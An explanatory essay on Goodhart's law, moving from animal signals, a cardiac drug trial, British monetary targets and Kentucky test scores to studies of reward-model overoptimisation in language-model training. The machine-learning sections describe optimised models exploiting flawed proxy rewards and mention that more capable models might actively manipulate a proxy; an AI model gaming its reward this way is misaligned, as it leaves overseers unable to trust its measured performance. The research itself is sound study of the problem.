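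Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it exaggerates a cue beyond its natural range and gets a stronger response than the real thing. A male's preference for larger females would do no harm while no female was as large as a bottle. But the bottle test was small and offered the males no live female for comparison, so it shows that bottles attract male beetles but not whether the males prefer them to females. Gwynne and Rentz warned that litter could interfere with breeding, but they did not measure how many matings the population lost.

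Some aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, but some roads and buildings polarise light more strongly than a stream does. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* reports that insects lay eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die. Ecologists call a place an ecological trap when animals choose it even though they would survive or reproduce better somewhere else within reach.

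Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017), in *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, measured the harm an ecological trap did to a whole population. They followed 54 young African penguins by satellite after the birds first left their colonies in Namibia and South Africa. The birds swam to cool water rich in chlorophyll, which indicates plankton. They swam much faster than the currents and in different directions, so they were not simply drifting. Plankton used to be a sign of sardines and anchovies. The plankton is still there, but fishing and changes in the ocean have removed the fish from much of the area.

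In the Western Cape, 19% of juvenile penguins survived their first year after the fish moved away, compared with an average of 50% before 2001. Sherley and colleagues put both rates into a population model. It predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in 2015 with the lower rate, close to the observed decline, and 5,026 with the higher rate. The colonies would have shrunk either way, by about 21% a year with the trap and 16% without it. The comparison assumes that young penguins would survive as well as they did before 2001 if they avoided the waters the fish had left, which nobody has observed.

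Only the bottles closely match extremal Goodhart, because their cue is more extreme than anything in the beetles' past. The penguins follow chlorophyll at the same levels as their ancestors did. Fishing fleets and a changing ocean broke the link between chlorophyll and food, and would have done so however weakly the penguins responded to chlorophyll. A proxy can therefore fail without any optimisation, because conditions have changed.

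### Raising the proxy without raising the goal

Suppose that pupils who read a lot at home tend to be good at both spelling and comprehension. Let *X* stand for home reading, *M* for spelling and *G* for comprehension:

*M* = *X* + *a*

*G* = *X* + *b*

Here *a* and *b* stand for everything else that affects each skill, and all three quantities are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A school that admits pupils with a spelling score of 4 can expect them to score 2 on comprehension. But if it takes average pupils and drills them until their spelling has risen by 4, their comprehension stays at 0, because the drill changes only *a*. If the drill also lowers comprehension by 0.2 points for every point it adds to spelling, their comprehension falls to −0.8.

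Encouraging pupils to read at home would improve both their spelling and their comprehension. But if every pupil ended up reading the same amount, the remaining differences in spelling would come only from *a*, so a spelling score would no longer indicate who understands what they read. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal Goodhart too, though they note that the overall outcome may still be better than before.

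An intervention can also act on a step in the causal chain between the goal and the measure. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A drug that only reduces fever lowers the reading but does not treat the infection. Holding the thermometer in cold water lowers the reading without cooling the patient.

These failures can happen even when the theory is correct. An engineer may know exactly how wind speed determines a windmill's output and still get less power than expected from a valley full of windmills, because the windmills slow the wind.

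### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs suppress them, and in the 1980s doctors hoped that doing so would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

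The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Their average age was 61. Doctors first gave every patient a drug and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 it had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. This design favoured the proxy, since it excluded anyone whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

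By then 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final figures, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also summarises, cover an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
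| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the trial continued with moricizine alone, in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Moricizine also raised mortality early in treatment.

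The drugs may have failed to help because a badly damaged heart causes both extra beats and sudden death, so removing the beats would leave the danger in place. But that alone would have left mortality equal in the two groups. Mortality more than doubled with the drugs, so they must also have done harm by some other route. In 1991 the investigators wrote that they did not know the mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply in these patients, few of whom had had an operation to restore the supply. It argues that guidelines went too far when they extended the ban on such drugs to people with other kinds of heart disease.

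Ordinary monitoring had missed the danger. Records on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of it, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Within the trial, fainting and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Doctors also expect some patients with damaged hearts to die suddenly, so without a placebo group, a death on the drug would have looked like one the drug had failed to prevent.

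### Telling the two failures apart

In extremal Goodhart, raising the proxy a little improves the goal, and the relationship fails only at high values. In causal Goodhart, the relationship can fail as soon as somebody intervenes to raise the proxy, even though cases where it is naturally high continue to do well. A small randomised trial can distinguish the two. If the goal improves along with the proxy, the causal link is probably real, but the trial doesn't show whether much larger increases would work. If the goal doesn't improve, making the same intervention milder or stronger is unlikely to help.

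By this test, the proxy in the heart trial seems to have failed because it lacked a causal link to survival. Having few extra beats is common in healthy people, so the drugs were not pushing patients towards values that doctors had never seen. Patients who naturally had few extra beats did survive better. However, the trial did not compare doses, so we can't rule out that a smaller dose would have been harmless.

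Some interventions fail only when they are large, so the failure looks extremal. Hundreds of windmills slow the wind, for example, but a few barely affect it. One way to find the cause is to look at places where the proxy is just as high without any intervention. If the goal is high there too, the intervention broke the link. If the goal is low, the extreme value is the more likely cause. This comparison is impossible for values that have never occurred naturally, and a strong optimiser often reaches such values.

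## When those being measured respond to the measure

In adversarial Goodhart, agents with goals of their own respond to a proxy in ways that stop it tracking the regulator's goal. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores gains from high scores, and a bank that pays a penalty when its deposits grow too fast gains from a low figure for deposit growth. Patients in the arrhythmia trial, by contrast, earned no money from a good reading on the heart monitor.

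This can happen even when the regulator pays no one. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which an agent merely knows how the regulator will choose. Suppose a consumer magazine recommends every product that scores above 5 in its tests. A manufacturer has four products, all with a true quality of 5. The test overrates two of them by 2 points and underrates the other two by 2. In each pair, one product is very profitable and the other is not. The manufacturer submits the profitable overrated product and the unprofitable underrated one. This looks like a fair sample, since on average the two are no more profitable or overrated than the whole range. But the magazine recommends only the very profitable product, because it scores 7 and the other scores 3.

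### The cheapest way to raise a score

More often, the regulator attaches a reward or a penalty to the measure. John and colleagues mention that Lincoln Electric paid its typists for each keystroke. Typing a letter served both the proxy, the keystroke count, and the goal of getting the letter written. Checking the letter for mistakes also served the goal but earned nothing. Some typists apparently tapped one key over and over during their lunch hours, which raised the count but did nothing for the goal.

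How much effort moves to actions like the last one depends on how much trouble they are. Suppose that raising a class's score through better teaching takes a teacher 1 unit of trouble for the first point, 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. Drilling the class on old test papers takes 4.5 units for every point, because it is dull and the teacher disapproves of it.

With a bonus worth 3 units per point, the teacher gains three points by teaching better and does no drilling. A bonus of 4 brings four points, all from better teaching. With a bonus of 8, the teacher still gains only four points from better teaching, because from the fifth point on, drilling takes less effort. The rest of the increase comes from drilling and can be large. Once the bonus per point exceeds the effort needed to gain a point by drilling, raising it further produces no more learning. If the drilling takes up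 lesson time, pupils learn less than they did with the smaller bonus.

The cost of drilling may also fall as teachers share old papers and get used to drilling. If it drops to 2.5, even the bonus of 3 brings only two points from better teaching. A scheme that works in its first year can therefore fail in its fifth, even if the regulator changes nothing.

### British monetary targets

Goodhart's own example came from banking. British governments in the 1970s wanted lower inflation, and many economists thought they could get it by slowing the growth of the money supply. From December 1976 the official target was for £M3, which was roughly cash plus the sterling deposits that UK residents held in banks. Officials could use it as a proxy because of its apparent relationship with spending:

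money × velocity = total spending

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average pound is spent on the country's output. If it is constant, 10% more money goes with 10% more spending. According to the Bank of England's *Some aspects of UK monetary policy*, the targets rested on the belief that velocity would be reasonably stable and predictable.

Signs of trouble appeared before the first published target. In 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33%, according to the Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme*. Overdraft rates changed more slowly than the rates banks paid on large deposits, so a big company could sometimes borrow £1 million on overdraft at, say, 12% and deposit it elsewhere at 13%, making £10,000 a year. This was called round tripping, and it added £1 million to the measured money supply even though the company had bought nothing.

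The authorities tried to slow monetary growth by making banks place more funds with the Bank of England. Banks responded by bidding harder for deposits rather than lending less, and deposit rates rose. The Bank concedes in its account that this pressure may have made round tripping more common. If so, the attempt to reduce monetary growth helped to inflate the figure.

In December 1973 the authorities introduced a more direct control, which became known as the corset. A bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. The share rose with the size of the excess, from 5% to 50%. The corset was in force for three periods, the last from June 1978 to June 1980.

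Banks and borrowers found ways round the penalty. A company that needed money could issue a bill, which is a promise to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. Its bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and the company sold it to an investor who would otherwise have put the money in a bank deposit. The company got its loan and the investor got a safe asset, but no deposit appeared on the bank's balance sheet. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British residents could also borrow from banks overseas and deposit money there. The banks were avoiding a penalty and the companies were looking for credit, and none of those involved needed to care about the money supply figures.

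Hansard (1981) records the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, telling the Commons that the corset had only made the published figures artificially low, and that they had been artificially high since it ended. He had an interest in a statistical explanation, because he was accounting for rapid money growth during his own time in office. The Bank of England took a more favourable view of the scheme and thought it had largely contained the growth of large deposits, though it had also diverted business into other channels.

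The relationship between money and spending then broke down more thoroughly. Velocity had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a sharp interruption in 1971–73. In his 1986 lecture *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor of the Bank of England said that it fell by an average of 4% a year after 1980. At that rate, if money grows by 10% in a year, spending grows by less than 6%. Britain had met its £M3 target in only two of the previous six years, and in one of those only because the government had first raised the target range.

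The British case is less clear evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests. The Governor attributed most of the change to deregulation, competition between banks and building societies, and high real interest rates. Accounts that paid no interest or needed only seven days' notice fell from 71% of the big London banks' deposits in 1980 to 41% in 1985. As deposits began to pay more interest, people and companies had more reason to keep savings in them, and money held as savings does little to push up prices. Much of this would probably have happened without any target. Germany and Switzerland also targeted the money supply, and in Germany the relationship between money and incomes stayed predictable for much longer.

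Inflation fell from a peak of over 20% to about 3% even though £M3, the proxy, kept overshooting its target. Hitting the target would have meant squeezing the economy harder than the goal of lower inflation required. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that the Chancellor had now set a £M3 target so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, so by Goodhart's law the figure would become reliable again. The 1987 Budget set no target for £M3.

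### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's 1976 critique explains how a statistical relationship can break even when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose firms used to hire more workers whenever prices rose unexpectedly, because each firm mistook the general rise for stronger demand for its own goods. The data from those years will show employment rising with inflation. If a government then creates inflation on purpose to raise employment, firms will learn to expect it and stop hiring extra workers in response. They are still pursuing profit, but the old data recorded their behaviour under a different policy. Lucas concluded that economists predicting the effect of a new policy need to model what people want and expect, and can't simply extend the old statistical pattern.

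### Kentucky's two sets of test scores

Schools offer clearer evidence than monetary policy when two tests measure the same pupils' progress and only one carries consequences. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test as part of broad school reforms. Schools earned money if their scores rose. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, they faced sanctions that could include a takeover if their scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise.

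Some of Kentucky's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. It brought individual schools neither money nor penalties, so they had little reason to prepare for it. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the large rise in scores on the state's own test reflected real learning.

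Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994. A gain of that size would lift an average pupil above roughly 77% of the pupils of two years earlier. Fourth-grade reading scores on the national test did not improve. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the state gains were around four times as large. Fourth-grade scores rose by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on the state test and just under 0.2 on the national test. In the eighth grade, the gains were about 0.5 on the state test and just over 0.1 on the national test.

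The two tests may have covered different material, so pupils could have learned a lot that only the state test measured. This could explain part of the gap, but a pupil who reads much better should do at least somewhat better on any reasonable reading test, and national reading scores did not rise. Pupils may also have made little effort on the national test, which didn't count. That would lower the national scores in every year, and it would hide a gain only if effort had fallen over time.

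Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the first gains in scores far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills. Neither preparation nor familiarity is necessarily cheating. Pupils who have seen a type of question before will answer it better the next year, even if nobody tried to game the test.

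The comparison shows that the state scores exaggerated progress, but it doesn't show that pupils learned less than they would have without the test. Mathematics improved on both measures, though we can't credit the test with that without knowing what would have happened otherwise. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's reading scores on the national test also rose significantly between 1994 and 1998. Researchers first had to check whether the rise was due to the exclusion of pupils with disabilities, because even a test without stakes can mislead if the group of pupils taking it changes.

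Kentucky had to decide whether to keep paying for scores whose meaning was uncertain. In a draft review obtained by Education Week (1998), the reviewers said they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed its system. Teachers would then have waited at least two years for the money they had been promised.

### Signals that evolve without intention

Typists and teachers know what raises their score, but natural selection can produce the same result in animals that don't. Many female fish and birds prefer redder males, and biologists often treat the colour as a proxy for a male's health, because the usual pigments come from his food. John and colleagues report that some male fish have evolved the ability to make a different red pigment, which may take fewer resources. Some male birds have evolved feather structures that make the same amount of pigment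 look brighter. A mutation that makes a male redder spreads if it wins him more matings, whether or not he is healthier.

Newborn opossums have to crawl to their mother's teats, and there may not be enough for all of them. John and colleagues cite an observation of 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Speed is a plausible proxy for general health, but a weak newborn that has put most of its growth into its forelimbs can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. Opossums are indeed born with exceptionally strong forelimbs.

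A male nursery web spider courts a female by offering her an insect wrapped in silk, and they mate while she eats it. Some males wrap an empty insect skeleton or a bit of plant instead. In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) gave some males a fly to offer, some only inedible items such as cotton balls, dried flower heads and the remains of prey, and others nothing.

All 40 males that offered a fly mated. So did 12 of the 13 that wrapped a worthless item, compared with 9 of 20 in the group with nothing to give. The females were evidently accepting males for having a parcel, and the silk hid what was in it. A tendency to wrap whatever is at hand will spread if it leads to more offspring, even if the males don't understand why it works.

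The females could check a gift a second time, however, by trying to eat it. When it proved worthless, they allowed less time for sperm transfer than they did with a real gift. This puts the deceiver at a disadvantage if the female also mates with other males, which may be why genuine gifts remain common. Albo and colleagues found no clear harm from the worthless gifts to the females' eggs, offspring or lifespan. But these were well-fed laboratory spiders that each received a single gift, and a missed meal may do more harm to a hungry female in the wild.

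Deception has gone further in a related South American spider. *Females of a gift-giving spider do not trade sex for food gifts* (Pandulli-Alonso, Quaglia and Albo, 2017) reports that 70% of the gifts in nature are worthless. Females mated about as often whether hungry or well fed, and whether the gifts were edible or not. Offering a gift still greatly improves a male's chances of mating, even though the gift is now poor evidence of a meal.

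### Signals that are costly or hard to fake

If males always gained by faking signals, females would gain nothing by attending to them. Some signals may remain informative because they harm a weak male more than a strong one. Suppose a male gains 10 units from mating, and each centimetre of tail takes 1 unit from a strong male and 2 from a weak one. If females accept only tails of at least 7 centimetres, a strong male who grows a 7-centimetre tail loses 7 units and has a net gain of 3. A weak male would lose 14 units and have a net loss of 4, so he is better off with a short tail. Females can then rely on a long tail to identify strong males.

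If females accepted 4 centimetres, a weak male would lose only 8 units by growing the tail and still end up 2 ahead, so both types would grow it and females could not use it to tell them apart. The signal would also fail if weak males evolved a tail that lost them only 1 unit per centimetre. A reliable signal therefore has to burden those who lack the quality it advertises more than those who have it, not just burden both.

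Biologists disagree about how often real signals work this way. John and colleagues note that some treat costly signalling as an established principle, while others call it an erroneous hypothesis.

Other signals are hard to fake because the quality itself produces them. A tiger can leave claw marks high on a tree only if it can reach that high, so the marks are a fair indication of its size. People can sometimes design measures like this. For example, an employer who needs a lifeguard can ask applicants to swim. Such measures are much harder to design when the goal is as broad as a good education, since any test short enough to take in a morning will leave easier ways to raise the score than becoming better educated.

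### Inflation that leaves the ranking intact

A proxy can also rise a long way and stay useful if the regulator only uses it to compare agents. If every student's mark goes up by 10, a university that admits the top hundred will admit the same people. The marks now overstate how much each student knows, but they still put students in the right order.

Gaming makes a ranking less accurate when some agents inflate their scores more than others. Suppose an agent's score is *M* = *G* + *a*, where *G* is ability, with a variance of 1, and *a* is the points gained by gaming. If every agent gains exactly 5 points, the correlation between *M* and *G* is still 1. If the gain averages 5 but varies between agents with a standard deviation of 1, independently of ability, the correlation falls to 0.71. The average gain does not affect the correlation.

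Inflation causes more trouble when a regulator uses the level of the score. Kentucky paid schools for gains over time, so inflated scores could earn them money. A scale with a maximum is also vulnerable, because once most students get the top grade, that grade no longer separates the best students from the good ones.

Even when the ranking stays the same, everyone may have to do more for the same result. Early in pregnancy, a mother's body once relied on luteinizing hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Over several rounds, embryos evolved to produce a mimic of the hormone and mothers evolved to require more. Human embryos now make enormous amounts of the mimic. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a proxy treadmill. Regulators may respond by demanding more of the same proxy or by adding new ones. Universities, for example, add new ones when they start to consider extracurricular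 activities because grades have become less informative.

It is hard for one regulator to curb the inflation of a measure when others don't. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

### Systems that change the people they measure

A measure can also fail because the system using it changes people, even if they aren't trying to influence the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed how this can happen by simulating a recommendation algorithm. The setting that scored best on the proxy did very badly on the goal.

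In the simulation, each piece of content is a number, and so is the user's taste, which starts at *θ* = 0.2. The user's taste after *t* recommendations is a weighted average of the original taste and everything the algorithm has shown so far:

*θ*ₜ = (*αθ* + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ) / (*α* + *t*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the recommendations, and *α* measures how firmly the original taste persists. In the proxy, *α* is 50, so after 50 recommendations the original taste still accounts for half of the current taste. The true value of *α* is 5, so the original taste accounts for only one eleventh by then.

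After each recommendation, the user says whether a higher or lower number would have been better. The algorithm moves in that direction by *ω*/*t*, so its steps get smaller over time. The designers choose the value of *ω* that, over 100 recommendations, would most please the imaginary user with firmer tastes. That value is 0.19, but the best value for the real user is 0.31. With 0.19, the real user gets less than 2% of the satisfaction that 0.31 would give.

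The size of this loss depends partly on how the simulation scores satisfaction. Each recommendation scores 1/(0.00001 + *d*²), where *d* is its distance from the user's current taste. An exact match scores 100,000, and a miss by 0.1 scores about 100. One exact match would therefore score more than the best setting's total for all 100 recommendations, so a few near-exact matches could account for most of the difference between the two settings. A scoring rule that gave less extra credit for near-exact matches might have produced a much smaller loss.

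Developers often test a new recommender algorithm on records of users' past behaviour, which cannot include the algorithm's effects on those users. More records would make the test more precise but would not fix this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users can make very large errors more common, although they describe this idea as speculative.

Their simulation also leaves open what the goal should be. Both the proxy and the goal compare each recommendation with the user's current taste, after it has drifted. An algorithm could therefore pull someone's taste far from where it began, serve the new taste well, and score very well on both. Someone who thinks the original taste matters would regard even the simulation's "true" goal as a failed proxy.

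## Overoptimisation measured in machine learning

Anyone running the simulated recommender could compute its goal exactly. A chatbot's goal is to give answers that people would judge to be good, and measuring this directly means paying people to read answers. Their judgements are noisy, so finding a turning point takes many of them at every level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large AI model in place of the people. They worked at OpenAI with language models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now very old, but researchers still build on the experiment's design.

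### A gold model in place of people

Developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score 100,000 pairs of answers, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

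In this experiment, the gold score is the goal and a smaller model's score is the proxy. Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, using two methods, and tracked both scores. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model stays unchanged and writes *n* answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they change the model in many small steps so that it produces answers with high proxy scores more often.

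One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers scored by a small proxy of 12 million parameters. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

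The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, and most people who know the riddle would disagree. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the average trend closely, but the example also shows the main limit of the method. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, but doesn't measure any further gap between the gold model and real people.

### The two curves

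Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. Their formulas use its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling, nobody has to estimate the divergence. If no two answers tie, an answer that beats a fraction *u* of all answers on the proxy becomes *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

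KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For the best of 1,000 samples this is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909, so *d* is about 2.43. For the best of 60,000, *d* is 3.16. Taking 60 times as many samples therefore increases *d* by only 30%.

The average gold score of the original model counts as zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the turning point is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score is *a*²/(4*b*). The score is back at zero when *d* is twice as large. The next table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 as an illustration.

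| Samples *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, sampling 1,000 answers instead of 147 would take nearly seven times the work and give a slightly worse result. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million samples.

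For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Its slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*. Setting this to zero gives log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so the turning point is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and the gold score there is *b* times *d*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.72, and returns to zero when *d* is 7.39. This curve can't be right for very small *d*, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without that defect, but those formulas fitted or extrapolated worse.

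Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and only then collected data up to 60,000. The new gold scores followed the curve well, which is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, since some formula will always fit. The researchers never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept climbing roughly in line with *d*.

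The value of *d* is a poor guide to which method optimises harder. Best-of-*n* sampling stays close to the original model, whereas reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence to produce the same improvement or the same damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't simply be applied to another.

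### What moves the turning point

Larger reward models made better proxies. *b* fell smoothly as they grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit came from the smaller *b*. A small drop in *b* can have a large effect because *b* appears inside an exponential. In the example above, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the turning point from 2.72 to 4.48 and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

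More data also improved every reward model once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger models generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how *a* and *b* depend on the amount of data.

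The researchers expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy sooner, since it might be better at finding high-scoring answers. They compared only two models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

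The usual penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the trade-off either. It raised the proxy score at any given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged, so its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

They also used the curve to predict what happens if developers collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model partway through. Suppose training covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new proxy, and *a* and *b* stay the same. Each round then adds (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

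*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

The turning point is now *k* times as far away and the peak is *k* times as high. This cannot hold for large *k*, because developers could then make a chatbot as good as they liked by dividing the training into enough rounds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test the prediction.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients through Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms. As with the exam marks, independent and normally distributed error would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and *a* to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the decline in the gold score, and so most of *b*, to extremal Goodhart. The reward model's scores become unreliable as training moves the answers away from those the reward model was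 trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra words have stopped helping.

This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment did not separate the causes. The theorems on tails show that an independent error with a heavy tail could also make the gold score fall, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their argument excludes only some kinds of noise. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They warned that more capable models might do so, and that the curves could then break down.

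### How much the amount of data matters

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question that the 2022 experiment had left open, which is how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. They started with a theoretical limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so even someone who used them perfectly could do no better than pick the best of 2*M*. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and every answer in the data is relevant to the prompt, the gain over the original model is at most

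*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*M*))

where *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed. For 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations, and for 300,000 comparisons to 5.2. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. *K* should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger *K* adds only the risk of overoptimisation.

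To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* sampling reached at any *n*, and they fitted four formulas to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, log *M* 99.0%, √*M* 80% and *M* 57%.

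These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data or its square root. They are much weaker evidence on whether √(log *M*) is better than log *M*, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the two larger proxies, √(log *M*) predicted significantly better, but with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, log *M* fitted slightly better. The pattern held even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's actual preference. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human judgements, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a language model.

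The same rise and fall has been found in other settings. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues, who found it when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse writer

Some newer reward models give their verdicts in words, and some write out their reasoning first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such models to train language models to write stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers preferred. On stories it had not seen, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. The "answer-only" judges just named the better story, while the "thinking" judges wrote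 out their reasoning first.

When Raychev and colleagues trained story writers with thinking judges and answer-only judges, the answer-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means winning about two comparisons in three. In five of the eight, the lead exceeded the measured uncertainty. Yet a developer would naturally have picked a thinking judge for the training, because on a fixed set of story pairs written by people, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

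The gold ratings also fell after their peak. By the end of training, models trained by answer-only judges had lost 60 points on average, and those trained by thinking judges had lost 130. One model trained by a thinking judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. A model trained with an untrained judge of the same size finished at 542, although that judge agreed with the gold judge far less often on the fixed pairs.

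The same thing happened with a single judge at different stages of its training. A thinking judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better writer. Raychev and colleagues note that others, including Wen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues in 2025, had already found that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train another model. People wrote the stories in the fixed test, but when the judge is used to train a writer, it has to compare stories from a model that changes in response to its verdicts.

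These results only partly match those of Gao and colleagues. Larger judges again did better, even when they were larger than the model they were training. But with thinking judges, the largest writer peaked after about 130 steps, a medium one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of writer size, though they measured the peak by KL divergence, not training steps. Loosening the constraint that keeps a writer close to its starting point raised the gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. The writers were still short of the turning point over that range, so a tight constraint mostly stopped them from improving.

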